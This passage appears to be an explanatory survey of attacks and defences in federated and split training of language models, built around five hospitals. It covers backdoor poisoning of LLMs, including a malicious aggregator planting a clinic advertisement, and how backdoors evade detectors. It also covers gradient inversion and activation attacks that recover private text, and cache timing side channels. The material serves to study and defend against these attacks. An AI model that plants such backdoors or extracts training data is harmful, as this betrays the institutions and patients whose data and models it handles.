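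The table shows the result of each rule for the malicious update of 20 and for an update of 3.0, which might come from an honest hospital with unusual patients.

| Rule | E sends 20 | E sends 3.0 | Byzantine hospitals allowed, out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.84 | 1.44 | 0 |
| Median | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean (one value dropped at each end) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Krum (f = 1) | 1.0 or 1.1 | 1.0 or 1.1 | 1 |
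| Clipping (C = 1.5) | 1.14 | 1.14 | No fixed limit; each contributes at most 0.3 either way |

The guarantee in the last column is weaker than it seems. A rule that allows for two Byzantine participants limits the damage, but the result can still be wrong. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest values of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose average is 0.1, and two malicious values of −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, so the weight moves in the wrong direction.

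The paper's attacks assume that the attackers know the rule and can see the honest updates. Against Krum, the attackers all send the same small update, in the opposite direction to the average honest update. The distance between identical updates is zero, so they get low scores and Krum may select one. The proof covers large groups in which nearly half the members are attackers, so it does not apply to one attacker among five hospitals.

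The median and trimmed mean are also weaker in large models, because they handle each weight separately and small errors in millions of weights can add up to a large overall error. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) shows that, if little is known about how honest updates vary, the error of both rules can exceed the best achievable by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of weights. For the 16,777,216 weights that Chen and colleagues trained, this worst-case factor would be about 4,096, so the guarantees are of little use for a language model.

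### When the unusual hospital is honest

Suppose that nobody has broken into E. It serves a mining region where dust-related lung disease is common, and its honest update is 3.0. An ordinary average would give 1.44, which takes some account of E's patients, but the median is still 1.1. If this happens in every round, the joint model learns to suit the patients of A to D and learns almost nothing from E's miners.

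Adjusting the rule cannot solve this, because the aggregator receives only numbers. Any setting loose enough to accept a value of 3.0 from an honest participant will also accept it from a malicious one.

The problem hardly arises if all participants draw their data from the same population, because honest updates then differ only by chance. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) shows that under suitable assumptions the error of the trimmed mean is then roughly proportional to

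α / √r + 1 / √(r × n)

where α is the Byzantine share, r is the number of records per participant and n is the number of participants. A hundred times more records make the error ten times smaller. With non-identical data, more records do not have this effect. They would only make it more certain that E's patients differ from the others.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how much these differences cost. They describe the disagreement among honest participants with two numbers, G and B:

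average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² ≤ G² + B² × ‖ḡ‖²

Here gᵢ is the gradient of honest participant i, and ḡ is the average of the honest gradients. At the best joint model ḡ is zero, so G limits how much the hospitals still disagree there. B limits how much the disagreement can grow when the model is far from that point. If f of the n participants are Byzantine, no algorithm can guarantee a useful result for all data that fit this description unless

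f / n < 1 / (2 + B²)

Even below that limit, the guaranteed error cannot be smaller than

(1 / 8μ) × f × G² / (n − (2 + B²) × f)

The error is the trained model's loss on the honest participants' data minus the loss of the best possible model on the same data, and μ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around that best model. The formula applies to smooth, bowl-shaped loss functions. Allouah and colleagues derive a similar limit for the more irregular losses of neural networks.

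With five hospitals, B² has to be below 3 if one is Byzantine and below 0.5 if two are. With one Byzantine hospital, the smallest possible error is G² / (8μ × (3 − B²)), which is 30 times as large when B² is 2.9 as when it is 0. The familiar limit, that fewer than half of the participants can be Byzantine, applies only when B is 0.

The proof formalises the dilemma over E by constructing two situations in which the aggregator receives the same information but different participants are honest. The aggregator must give the same answer in both, so it will be wrong in at least one. A better formula would not prevent this error, but outside information might. With only five hospitals, someone could call E and ask about its patients before excluding it.

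Existing rules fall short even of this limit. A rule's quality depends on its coefficient κ. The squared distance between the rule's result and the honest average is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates. For a slight variant of Krum, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives κ = 6 × (1 + f / (n − 2f)), which is 8 when one of five hospitals is an attacker. The convergence guarantee of Allouah and colleagues requires κ × B² < 1, so B² would have to be below 0.125. The best possible κ in this case is 1/3, which would allow any B² below 3.

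Allouah and colleagues also tested four rules on handwritten digits, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, after a step that mixes each update with its nearest neighbours. Each of the ten honest participants held examples of only one digit. All four rules failed once more than a quarter of the participants were Byzantine. In a group of five hospitals, one compromised hospital is below that threshold, but two are well above it. Real hospitals' data would differ less than the data in this test, and on a simpler regression task the trimmed mean succeeded with three Byzantine participants out of ten.

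Treating suspected participants less harshly would at least reduce the harm to honest outliers. *FedSurrogate* (2026) keeps a flagged participant in the average but replaces the layers most likely to contain a backdoor with those of its nearest trusted neighbour. If the aggregator flagged E by mistake, E would still influence the other layers. However, the replaced layers might be the ones that store what makes E's patients different.

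### Looking for updates that agree too closely

Backdoors are harder to stop with these rules than sabotage, because a backdoored update may look much like an honest one. Chen and colleagues tested RFA, an aggregation method that gives less weight to updates that differ more from the rest, on jointly trained language models. Five types of backdoor still worked on 47% to 91% of the inputs that contained their triggers.

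Their own method, FedGraph, starts from nearly the opposite assumption to Krum's. Krum trusts updates that lie close together. In the fine-tuning of language models, Chen and colleagues observed that honest updates vary because participants hold different texts, while malicious ones resemble each other because they all teach the same backdoor. The aggregator therefore looks for a minority that agrees too closely:

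1. It measures the cosine similarity of every pair of updates, which compares their directions and ignores their sizes.
2. It draws a graph in which each participant is a point, and links every pair whose similarity exceeds 0.8.
3. For each participant, it calculates the number of links, how often the participant lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to everyone else.
4. It looks for a cluster of participants with similar values that contains more than half of the group, and excludes everyone outside it from that round's average.

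Chen and colleagues tested FedGraph with ten participants, up to four of whom were malicious and had poisoned half of their local data. In one experiment, the attackers taught Meta's LLaMA-2 model to answer with insults after a trigger. The attack succeeded 44% to 92% of the time with ordinary averaging, depending on the type of trigger, and never with FedGraph. On the same task, FedGraph detected 95.5% of malicious updates and wrongly excluded 2.3% of honest ones. Two earlier defences, FLAME and FreqFed, detected 16% and 23% of malicious updates, respectively, and excluded about half of the honest ones.

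The paper's abstract describes attack success as consistently below 10%, but some of the paper's results are higher. When attackers tried to make the model misjudge film reviews, 29% to 50% of reviews with a trigger still received the attackers' chosen label. Reviews without a trigger received that label about as often, so much of this may be ordinary error. In an experiment with harmful requests, one trigger still worked 21% of the time on LLaMA-2.

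A lone attacker is harder for the hospitals to detect, because there are no other malicious updates for its own to resemble. With one malicious participant in ten, FedGraph caught only 30% to 40% of the malicious updates and excluded 8% to 14% of the honest ones. Lone attackers were also less effective, succeeding 0% to 37% of the time without any defence. FedGraph also struggled when participants' local data differed greatly. In the most uneven split, for one type of trigger, it caught 56% of malicious updates and excluded 15% of honest ones, so E's miners could lose out here too.

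Chen and colleagues did not test FedGraph against an attack designed to evade it. They argue that attackers who hide by using fewer participants or poisoning less data end up with a weaker backdoor, and their measurements mostly support this. An attacker who had read the paper would probably try to make the malicious updates less alike, and the experiments do not show how well that would work.

### Backdoors that spread from peer to peer

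If the hospitals trained without an aggregator, each would receive updates from its neighbours and combine them itself. There might then be nobody who sees enough updates to draw FedGraph's graph. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studied this arrangement with 16 simulated participants, each connected to three others. The participants exchanged adapters, small sets of extra weights that they trained while leaving the original model unchanged.

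One attacker added a trigger word to 600 of its training instructions and replaced the answers with a refusal. After 24 rounds, the attacker's neighbours refused an average of 48% to 63% of requests containing the trigger, across four combinations of model and dataset. None of the neighbours had trained on a poisoned example, but each picked up part of the backdoor by averaging adapters and passed it on in the next round. The attacker discarded the adapters it received and sent out a freshly poisoned one every round, which may explain why the backdoor did not fade.

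The spread was also easy to miss at first. In one setting, the worst-affected honest participant's refusal rate stayed near normal for about twelve rounds and then climbed to 78%, so a test halfway through training could have found nothing.

Biswas and colleagues propose a defence called CHORUS, which judges an adapter by its behaviour. This works better for an unusual but honest hospital, whose adapter may be far from the others without containing a backdoor. Each participant runs two tests on every adapter it receives.

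In the copying test, the prompt contains an example of a refused request, followed by a similar request. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal much more often than a clean one, even if the example uses a different trigger word. Participants who received the same adapter share their results and reject it if most of them saw it refuse more than 25% of the time.

The memory test looks for a refusal that the adapter has learned by heart. Participants collect phrases that the adapter tends to produce, then measure how much more likely it is to produce a phrase after seeing it in the prompt. If the adapter already knows the phrase, seeing it again makes little difference. Each participant compares this increase with the increase for its own adapter:

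ratio = (increase for the received adapter) / (increase for one's own adapter)

In one case the increases were −0.08 and 1.07, giving a ratio of −0.07. CHORUS rejects an adapter if the ratio for any tested phrase is below 0.1. In the runs that Biswas and colleagues examined, malicious adapters never scored above 0.024 and honest ones never below 0.110, a fairly narrow gap.

In the main experiments, CHORUS rejected every malicious adapter in every round, and the neighbours' refusal rate fell to 2.2% or less. It also rejected up to 4.7% of honest adapters, compared with 34% to 37% for AlignIns, an earlier method that compares updates with one another. AlignIns excludes any update that is more than one standard deviation from the median on either of two measures. The value farthest from the median is always at least one standard deviation away, so AlignIns rejects at least one update in almost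 every round, whether or not there is an attacker.

CHORUS makes training three to four times slower, because participants must generate a lot of text to test each adapter. It also requires most of each participant's neighbours to be honest. The larger limitation for the hospitals is that both tests check for refusals. A backdoor that made the model overlook tumours would not cause refusals, so the hospitals would need to develop and test a different version.

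Biswas and colleagues tested CHORUS against an attacker who knew which trigger words the copying test would use and trained its adapter to pass. The adapter still failed in the early rounds, and its neighbours expelled it in round 5. In a later check in round 15, it would have passed the copying test, with refusal rates of 0% to 17%, but the memory test detected it. This was a single run, and the attacker had not trained against the memory test, so nobody knows whether an attacker could learn to pass both.

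### When the aggregator plants the backdoor

The median, Krum and FedGraph rely on an honest aggregator. A malicious aggregator can combine honest updates correctly and then change the result. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this attack on language models that answer medical, legal and mental-health questions. They aimed to make the model advertise a particular clinic within an otherwise normal answer when a patient asked it to suggest one.

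The aggregator had no access to the participants' records, and this turned out to matter. Zhu and colleagues first tried training the backdoor into the finished medical model with different kinds of text, using another language model to score its ordinary answers out of 10:

| Text used to plant the backdoor | Advertisement appeared when triggered | Score for ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (the honest joint model) | – | 7.69 |
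| Questions and answers invented by a language model | 93% | 4.67 |
| A different public medical dataset | 32% | 5.75 |
| The participants' own data | 95% | 7.47 |

The backdoor worked without degrading the model only when it was trained on the participants' own data. The aggregator could not read those data, so it recovered many of the words in the data by applying gradient inversion to the participants' updates. It then used a commercial language model to turn the words into realistic questions and answers, some of which included the advertisement. The aggregator trained the joint model on these just before releasing it, so no later round of honest training could weaken the backdoor.

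With text reconstructed this way, the same medical model included the advertisement in 95% of triggered answers, and its ordinary answers scored 7.41. Across four subject datasets, the attack succeeded 88% to 100% of the time on LLaMA-3.1-8B and 75% to 100% on Qwen3-8B. Reconstructing text from 5% of the updates was often enough. Secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the aggregator, did not prevent the attack, because the combined update still revealed enough about the data.

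A hospital that kept the earlier models could notice a poisoned release by measuring how much the model had changed. In two experiments, the poisoned release differed from the previous model by 2.4 and 2.9 times the usual change between rounds. Zhu and colleagues point out that an aggregator aware of this check could limit the size of its change or disguise it with other large changes. They did not test either method, so it is unclear how much of the backdoor would survive.

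Training the released model a little further on local data worked better. In the medical experiment, the advertisement's success rate fell from 95% to 80% after 20 small training steps, 42% after 40 and 8% after 100. The 100 steps used only 500 question-and-answer pairs, which a hospital could easily supply. For E, the extra training might also help the model fit its miners. Zhu and colleagues did not try to build a backdoor that would survive further training. The trigger was an ordinary request for a clinic, so normal training examples may have overwritten it more easily than they would a rare code word.

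The most direct way to check the aggregator's average would be for every hospital to recompute it. But each hospital would need the others' updates, which it could then search for traces of their patients. Cryptographic protocols such as ELSA can verify the aggregator's work without disclosing the updates, but Zhu and colleagues consider them still resource-intensive for models with billions of weights.

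## Recovering private data from shared updates and activations

An aggregator that receives every hospital's updates can search them for information about patients. One method, gradient inversion, works because training computes an update from the records by known steps, which an attacker can partly reverse.

### Why an update contains traces of its data

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers using a table called the embedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The row for a word that is not in the training text does not affect the loss, so its gradient is zero. The rows with non-zero gradients therefore reveal which words a note contained, though not their order, as with the simple word-count model described earlier.

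Some models reuse their embedding matrix to predict the next token. This gives every row a non-zero gradient, which makes it harder to tell which tokens were in the training data. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, tested both kinds of model on film reviews. With Pythia-160M, which has separate matrices, they identified 866 of the 921 different tokens in the data, with no false positives. With GPT-2, which shares one matrix, they found 875 of 906, but about four in five of their candidates were wrong.

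Gradients from later layers can expose whole inputs. Suppose a neuron computes h = w · x + b, where x is its input, w its weights and b an added constant. If δ is the rate at which the loss changes with h, then:

gradient for w = δ × x

gradient for b = δ

Dividing the weight gradient, δx, by the bias gradient, δ, gives the input x exactly. If x is (2, 5) and δ is 0.3, the attacker sees (0.6, 1.5) and 0.3, and the division gives (2, 5). If the update also includes a second record with x = (4, 1) and δ = 0.1, the gradients add up to (1.0, 1.6) and 0.4, and the division gives (2.5, 4.0), which matches neither record. Most updates mix many records, so the attacker's main problem is separating them.

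### From images to text

The first attacks, in 2019, recovered images. The attacker starts with random pixels, calculates the gradient they would produce, and adjusts them until that gradient resembles the observed one. Text is harder to recover because words, unlike pixels, cannot be adjusted gradually. Attacks on large language models followed from 2021, and some used a language model to favour plausible sentences.

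In 2024 an attack called DAGER recovered text almost exactly from batches of up to 128 sentences. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, explain the property it exploits. When a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, the gradient for those weights is

gradient = Zᵀ × D

Z has one row for each token in the batch, and D contains the rates at which the loss changes with the layer's outputs. Every column of the gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the tokens' vectors. Suppose each vector has three numbers and the batch has two tokens. The weighted sums then all lie in one plane. A word that was not in the batch will almost never have a vector in that plane, so the attacker can test each word in the vocabulary. With three tokens, the sums normally fill the whole space and every word passes the test.

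The length of these vectors is the model's hidden dimension, which is 768 for Pythia-160M. DAGER stops working as the number of tokens in the batch approaches that length. If four hospitals each train on 32 sentences of 16 tokens, their averaged update covers 2,048 tokens, so averaging seemed to offer good protection.

### One hospital against the other four

In November 2026 Shrikanth and colleagues published an attack that gets past this limit, and the attacker is an ordinary participant. It follows the protocol and uses only what every hospital receives, the joint model before and after a round. The difference between the two, divided by the learning rate (the size of the training step), gives the average update G. The attacker then subtracts its own update:

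R = (c × G − G_own) / (c − 1)

Here c is the number of participants and R is the average of the updates from everyone except the attacker. In the hospitals' first round, the updates were 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 0.8, so their average, G, was 1.0. If E is the attacker, R is (5 × 1.0 − 0.8) / 4 = 1.05, which is the average of the updates from A to D.

If only A and E took part, G would be 0.85 and R would be 2 × 0.85 − 0.8 = 0.9, which is A's update. When there are only two participants, such as the British and Thai sites that Garcia-Dias and colleagues linked, each can therefore work out the other's update from the average. Four colluding hospitals could recover the fifth's update in the same way. Cryptography that hides individual updates from the aggregator would not prevent this, because the attacker needs only the average.

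To get from R to sentences, the attack repeats four steps:

1. It lists the tokens that the others used, from the rows of the embedding gradient.
2. It assembles candidate sentences from these tokens, favouring fluent ones that fit the gradient of the model's output layer.
3. It calculates the gradient that each candidate would have produced and checks whether R contains it, at the same strength for several of the sentence's words.
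4. It subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences from R, which makes the remaining sentences easier to find.

The main test resembled the five hospitals, with one attacker and four other participants. Each of the four trained Pythia-160M on 32 film reviews, cut to 16 tokens. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 reviews exactly. Further passes recovered another 49, and none of the accepted sentences was wrong. From the same amount of text, the attack recovered 117 sentences from medical papers and 123 from company emails, including names and phone numbers.

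Shrikanth and colleagues also tested Pythia-410M and GPT-J-6B. They still recovered up to 80.2% of sentences exactly when the average contained up to four times as many tokens as the model has hidden dimensions. The share fell to about 40% with 512 very short reviews and approached zero in the largest averages, which had up to 65,536 tokens. The attack needs little compute at small scale, taking 11 to 19 minutes on a single graphics processor to recover most of 64 sentences.

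Three earlier attacks, including DAGER, recovered no complete sentence in any of these tests. The comparison is slightly unfair, because these attacks were designed for a server that sees individual updates, and DAGER cannot recover a sentence's last token.

The attack has requirements that the hospitals might not meet. The participants must train all of the model's weights, and the full version works only on models that run two parts of each layer in parallel, as Pythia and GPT-J do. Many models, including GPT-2, run them one after the other. On GPT-2, a reduced version of the attack accepted 57 sentences across all tests, and 38 of them were right. On the larger Mistral-7B, it recovered 7 of 32.

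The attack is also less effective on longer text. It recovered every email excerpt of up to 48 tokens but far fewer at 96 tokens, where a third of the sentences it accepted were wrong. Referral notes are often longer than 96 tokens.

Adding random noise to the shared gradient stopped the attack at every noise level tested. Clipping, which limits crude sabotage, made no difference because it scales every value in an update by the same factor. The attack also failed when the server used FedAdam, an aggregation method that rescales each weight's update separately, though Shrikanth and colleagues warn that a modified attack might account for this rescaling.

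### What ordinary training hides

Many published attacks assume conditions that favour the attacker. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) reviewed them in *SoK* and concluded that gradient inversion is "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". Strong results in those attacks often depended on active tampering with the model or on information that a server would not normally have, such as the participant's batch size and learning rate.

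Their main point concerns the number of training steps between reports:

steps = E × N / B

A participant that makes E passes through N records in batches of B takes E × N/B training steps. A hospital with 1,000 records and batches of 50 therefore takes 20 steps in a single pass. Its update is the sum of 20 gradients, each calculated on a slightly different model, and the attacker knows only the first of those models. Du and colleagues proved that reconstruction gets much harder as the number of steps grows. In their experiments, attacks worked only early in training, and simple measures such as rounding the gradients defeated them.

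Later work on text makes these conclusions less reassuring. Shrikanth and colleagues report the same recovery across 20 combinations of learning rate and number of local steps. This result needs confirming, because it is hard to reconcile with the proof and their description of the attack assumes that each participant sends a single gradient.

TIGER, an attack by Kalikman and colleagues, provides stronger evidence that rounding and light noise are not enough. It gradually adjusts a guess to bring it closer to the space that the gradient defines, so small errors matter less than in DAGER, which applies a strict test to each word. On the language model Gemma-3-4B, noise reduced DAGER's recovery to almost nothing, while TIGER still had a ROUGE-1 score above 0.7 with noise of standard deviation 0.001. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap between recovered and original words on a scale from 0 to 1. TIGER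 also worked on rounded gradients. A defence that completely stops one attack may therefore do little against another.

The hospitals' X-rays are probably safer than their notes. Du and colleagues found that image attacks failed to recover the fine details that contained the private information, whereas a few recovered words can identify a patient or a disease. An update from a single training step on a few notes is the easiest to attack. A hospital can avoid sending such an update by training on many records first, but this doesn't guarantee privacy, especially if the aggregator is malicious.

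### Models altered to leak

Many groups now freeze the original model and train only adapters, the small sets of extra weights described earlier. The most common kind, LoRA, represents each change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, whose width, the rank, is typically between 1 and 64. The embedding matrix is frozen, so it has no gradient to share, and DAGER works only if the batch has no more tokens than the rank. LoRA therefore seems to protect privacy as well as save computation.

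*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) showed that this protection fails if the server supplies a doctored model. The attack sets the frozen weights so that tokens pass through the layers almost unchanged. Each column of an adapter's gradient then contains mostly the token at one chosen position. With rank-4 adapters, each layer exposes four tokens, so four layers expose a whole 16-token text. Recovery was close to perfect on three of the four models tested. The attack recovered at least 97.8% of tokens with eight texts in a batch, and 42% to 52% with 64, depending on the dataset.

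Sami and colleagues made no attempt to keep the doctored model useful, arguing that participants rarely watch training closely and that one round is enough to steal the data. Training may go unwatched on phones that update overnight, but hospitals would normally test a diagnostic model before training it further, which would probably expose this one.

A subtler attack passes such tests. In *From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered an adapter so that it stores training records. Unlike the backdoors in earlier sections, this "privacy backdoor", as they call it, has no trigger and does not change the model's answers.

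The attack uses the division shown earlier, which recovers a neuron's exact input from its two gradients. To keep records from mixing, the adapter has thousands of neurons, each responding only to inputs within its own narrow range. Ideally, only one record changes each neuron, and only once during local training, so the records stay separate even in an update built up over many steps. The adapter then adds the same number to every element of the model's internal vectors, but the next layer subtracts each vector's average, which cancels the addition.

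Shi and colleagues tested the attack with ten participants, each of whom trained on 800 texts in 16 steps. The attacker needed 2,000 public texts similar to the private ones. Across four language models and four datasets, the attack recovered between 53% and 80% of the target's texts, although the paper's abstract gives 59% to 79%.

With plain gradient descent, the recovered texts were almost identical to the originals. With AdamW, a more common method that adjusts each step using past gradients, average similarity ranged from 0.52 to 0.93, where 1 means the same meaning. In one example, many small words were wrong, but the date and most of the place names were correct. Those might be the most sensitive parts of a medical note.

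The attack also works if cryptography lets the server see only the sum of the updates. The server sends its target the working backdoor and sends everyone else a version that almost never activates, so the relevant part of the sum comes from the target alone.

The hospitals could detect this targeted version by comparing hashes of the adapters they receive. If the server sent the same backdoor to everyone, the hashes would match. The server could still collect records but would not know which hospital they came from.

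Inspecting the adapter might catch either version. Du and colleagues consider malicious changes to a model easy to detect. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes a statistical check of the model's weights before each round of local training, and argues that such checks make these attacks a minor threat in practice. Both papers are older than the two attacks described here, but a careful reviewer should notice that Shi and colleagues' adapter contains an unusual activation function and a matrix with identical rows. The danger is greatest when participants load what the server sends without checking it.

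### Masking the parts of a gradient that leak

If the server tries to learn private data but doesn't tamper with training, a participant can hide the most revealing parts of its gradient before sending it. *AEGIS* (2026) identifies these as the gradients of the attention layers, which combine information from different words; the embedding matrix; and the first step of the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. The defence freezes the attention layers, making their gradient zero, and adds noise to the other two gradients. The participant also trains on the masked gradient, so no unmasked copy remains.

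Masking one part is not enough, because an attacker can use another. The paper gives these results for DAGER on GPT-2:

| What the participant masks | Word overlap with the original (ROUGE-1) | Perplexity of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.000 | 26.0 |
| Attention | 0.509 | 27.2 |
| Embedding matrix | 1.000 | 24.6 |
| Attention and embedding matrix | 0.027 | 25.6 |
| All three parts | 0.024 | 25.6 |

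The full defence did not measurably worsen GPT-2's predictions, and on the larger GPT-2-XL perplexity improved from 25.7 to 22.1 (lower is better). Freezing the attention layers also reduced peak memory by 10% to 24%. Cruder defences did worse. On GPT-2, deleting 99% of the gradient still left a score above 0.39.

The paper reports tests of DAGER on 11 models. Its text gives a score of 0.005 or less under AEGIS, but its detailed results for nine of the models range from 0.02 to 0.09, which is still close to random guessing.

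Other attacks did better. An attacker who knew about the first two masks and used the feed-forward layers scored 0.292 on GPT-2-XL, and masking the third part reduced this to 0.036. On the smaller GPT-2, the third mask left the score at 0.265 at the usual setting and lowered it only when the researchers removed all of the clean signal from that part.

The GRAB attack, which matches gradients by trial and adjustment like the 2019 method, was only partly affected. Its score fell from 0.66 to 0.28 on film reviews and from 0.53 to 0.46 on Wikipedia text, but rose on dialogues. These figures are rough because they come from three to five sentences per dataset.

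All the tests used a single participant that shared one gradient, and the paper excludes malicious servers. The participant attack also relies on the embedding and feed-forward gradients, so AEGIS might well weaken it, but the paper does not test that. Masking therefore adds low-overhead protection against known attacks, but it lacks the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy.

### What a server learns from half a model

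When the hospitals use the finished model, they could keep the X-rays and notes on site by running its first layers themselves. They would send only the intermediate results, called activations, to the cloud company, which would run the remaining layers. This arrangement, called split inference, needs much less hardware at the hospital than running the whole model.

Activations turn out to be much easier to reverse than averaged updates, because they come from one prompt at a time. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, had a server start with random inputs and adjust them until the first layers produced the same activations:

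guess = the input x′ that minimises distance(F(x′), observed activations)

F stands for the layers the client runs, here the first five. At the end, the server replaces each adjusted vector with the nearest real token. With Qwen3-8B, the attack recovered more than 99% of the tokens in patients' questions to doctors, which averaged 112 tokens. It recovered more than 98% with most of the ten models tested. Recovering a 100-token prompt took about 40 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

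The server has to know the client's layers, but it usually would, because it supplied them or they come from a public model. Privately fine-tuning those layers seems to add little protection. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *LLM-Attack Suite*, attacked a fine-tuned GPT-2 split after its sixth layer. Their attack recovered 94.2% of tokens with only the public version of the client's layers, and 94.8% with the fine-tuned version.

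Simple defences also work poorly. Fan and colleagues added random noise to the activations of Qwen3-0.6B. With a noise variance of 0.1, about 97% of the tokens in the reconstructed medical questions were still correct. A variance of 1 reduced this to 4% but also made the model's answers useless. Setting the smallest half of the activations to zero barely helped.

Running more layers at the hospital helped somewhat. With half the activations set to zero, the share of the original tokens recovered fell from 99.6% with two layers to 75.8% with seven. Fan and colleagues propose adding noise in the directions that most disrupt reconstruction and least affect the answer, and report that this balances privacy and accuracy better than random noise.

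This attack depends less on favourable conditions than any other in this section. The server needs only the data it already receives under the protocol, and the calculation takes little compute. The same applies when several companies or volunteers each run some of a model's layers, since whoever runs the second group of layers receives the first group's activations. If the hospitals chose split inference only for privacy, they would get very little privacy from it.

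Splitting a model during training creates a further leak, because gradients also pass between the client and the server. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys*, examined a system that mixed real data with decoys before sending the mixture to an untrusted server. The client kept the correct answers, so it calculated the loss and returned a gradient. The loss excluded the decoys, so their gradients were exactly zero, and the server could identify every real row in all nine runs. The system had passed its privacy check because the check covered the mixed data but not the returned gradient. Clipping that gradient and adding noise closed this leak and raised the loss by only about 0.01, though five other classes of attack remained untested.

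Returned gradients also help an attacker reconstruct the text. In the GPT-2 experiment from *LLM-Attack Suite*, they raised the share of recovered tokens from 94.20% to 97.38%. The share of 32-token passages recovered without error rose much more, from 13.71% to 37.77%. If token errors were independent, the two token rates would give about 15% (0.942³²) and 43% (0.974³²) of passages without an error, which roughly matches the measured results.

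The choice of measure can therefore make a defence look better or worse than it is. One defence, which blends each activation with a decoy, cut the share of passages recovered without error to 1.5% or less. The attacker still recovered 83% to 91% of tokens and 48% to 66% of people's names, and perplexity rose by more than a quarter. Recovery also depends on the type of text. A simpler attack recovered every token of some artificial clinical notes but only 63% of tokens in Wikipedia text. The notes followed a regular template, so real records would probably be harder to recover, though referral notes also contain many stock phrases.

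### What other customers learn from a shared cache

A hospital that sends whole prompts to a cloud company shares that company's machines with other customers. As a language model reads a prompt, the server stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache. If another prompt begins with the same words, the server can reuse those results and answer sooner. Another customer can therefore send a guessed prompt and time the response. A fast answer suggests somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. If a hospital's notes all start with the same template, an attacker who knows the template only has to guess what follows it.

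Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, lists earlier attacks with impressive results. One detected cached prompts 99% of the time with 0.3% false alarms, and another recovered 62% of inputs exactly in a medical setting. The paper then measures what happens on a live server when other customers are busy. It expresses the strength of the timing signal as

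d = (average time without the cache − average time with it) / typical variation in the times

On the main test server, which already had some real traffic, d was 0.78. When Abu Bakar added two simulated customers who sent requests continuously, d fell to 0.21, and adding more customers made no clear difference. The cached request was the faster of a pair 79% of the time without the extra load and 63% of the time with it, compared with 50% expected by chance.

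An attacker can compensate by repeating the test. Under Abu Bakar's majority-vote formula, nine pairs at 63% would give the right answer about 80% of the time if the errors are independent. On a second set-up with two linked machines, the signal started higher but also fell sharply, from 3.42 to 0.51. Results with different serving software were inconclusive. These attacks are thus less reliable on busy servers than in quiet laboratory tests, but Abu Bakar explicitly does not count load as a defence.

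The most direct fix is to give each customer a separate cache. *Mirage* (2026) notes that this removes timing effects between customers but loses the speed gained by sharing cached entries between prompts that begin the same way. A compromise called SafeKV isolates only the entries it classifies as sensitive, and its developers report stopping more than 94% of attacks on average. That may not be enough for medical notes, where a missed entry could contain a diagnosis.

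At least one widely used program, vLLM, already offers separate caches. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) reports that version 0.9 added a "cache salt", a value that requests can include so that only those with the same value share cached results. The hospitals could ask their host to use a different salt for each of them, though answers would be slightly slower. This would protect them from other customers but not from the host, which can still read every prompt unless it runs the model on encrypted processors.

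## Secure aggregation, differential privacy and their conflict with detecting poisoned updates

To average the hospitals' updates, the aggregator needs only their sum. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the aggregator this sum but no individual update, so the aggregator cannot search hospital B's update for traces of B's patients. For the same reason, it cannot check whether B's update is poisoned.

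### Adding numbers without reading them

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) sets out the standard design. Every pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the aggregator adds up the messages. The arithmetic is modulo a fixed number, so values wrap around. Modulo 1,000, the number after 999 is 0, and −4 is the same as 996.

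Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 3, 5 and 4. A and B share the mask 7, A and C share 2, and B and C share 6.

| Hospital | Update | Masks | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | + 7 + 2 | 12 |
| B | 5 | − 7 + 6 | 4 |
| C | 4 | − 2 − 6 | 996 |

The messages add up to 1,012, which is 12 modulo 1,000, the same as 3 + 5 + 4. In practice the hospitals would draw each mask at random from 0 to 999. Every message is then equally likely whatever the update, so a message on its own contains no information about the update.

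If an intruder at C replaces its update of 4 with 400, C's message becomes 400 − 2 − 6 = 392. This looks no more suspicious than 996, because an honest update of 4 would also have produced 392 if C's masks had added up to 612. The total is now 408. If the aggregator knows that honest updates stay below 10, it can tell that somebody cheated, but not who. It can only discard the round, and the intruder can spoil the next one too. An intruder who used 9 instead of 400 would go undetected.

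A real update has millions of values, each of which needs its own mask. To avoid sending one another all these masks, the hospitals each publish a public key, and each pair uses its keys to compute the same secret seed. Both then feed the seed into a generator, which gives them the same long series of random-looking numbers to use as masks. For 1,024 phones with about a million 16-bit values each, Bonawitz and colleagues report 1.73 times as much traffic as sending the updates openly. A formula in the earlier *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives only about 1.19 times for five hospitals with a large model.

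### Hospitals that drop out and hospitals that collude

If C's connection fails after the hospitals have agreed on their masks, the messages from A and B add up to 16 instead of 8, because the masks they share with C no longer cancel. To prepare for this, each hospital splits its secret key into shares and gives one to each of the others. Any t shares can reconstruct the key, but fewer reveal nothing about it. If C drops out, the aggregator collects t shares of C's key, works out C's masks and removes them from the total.

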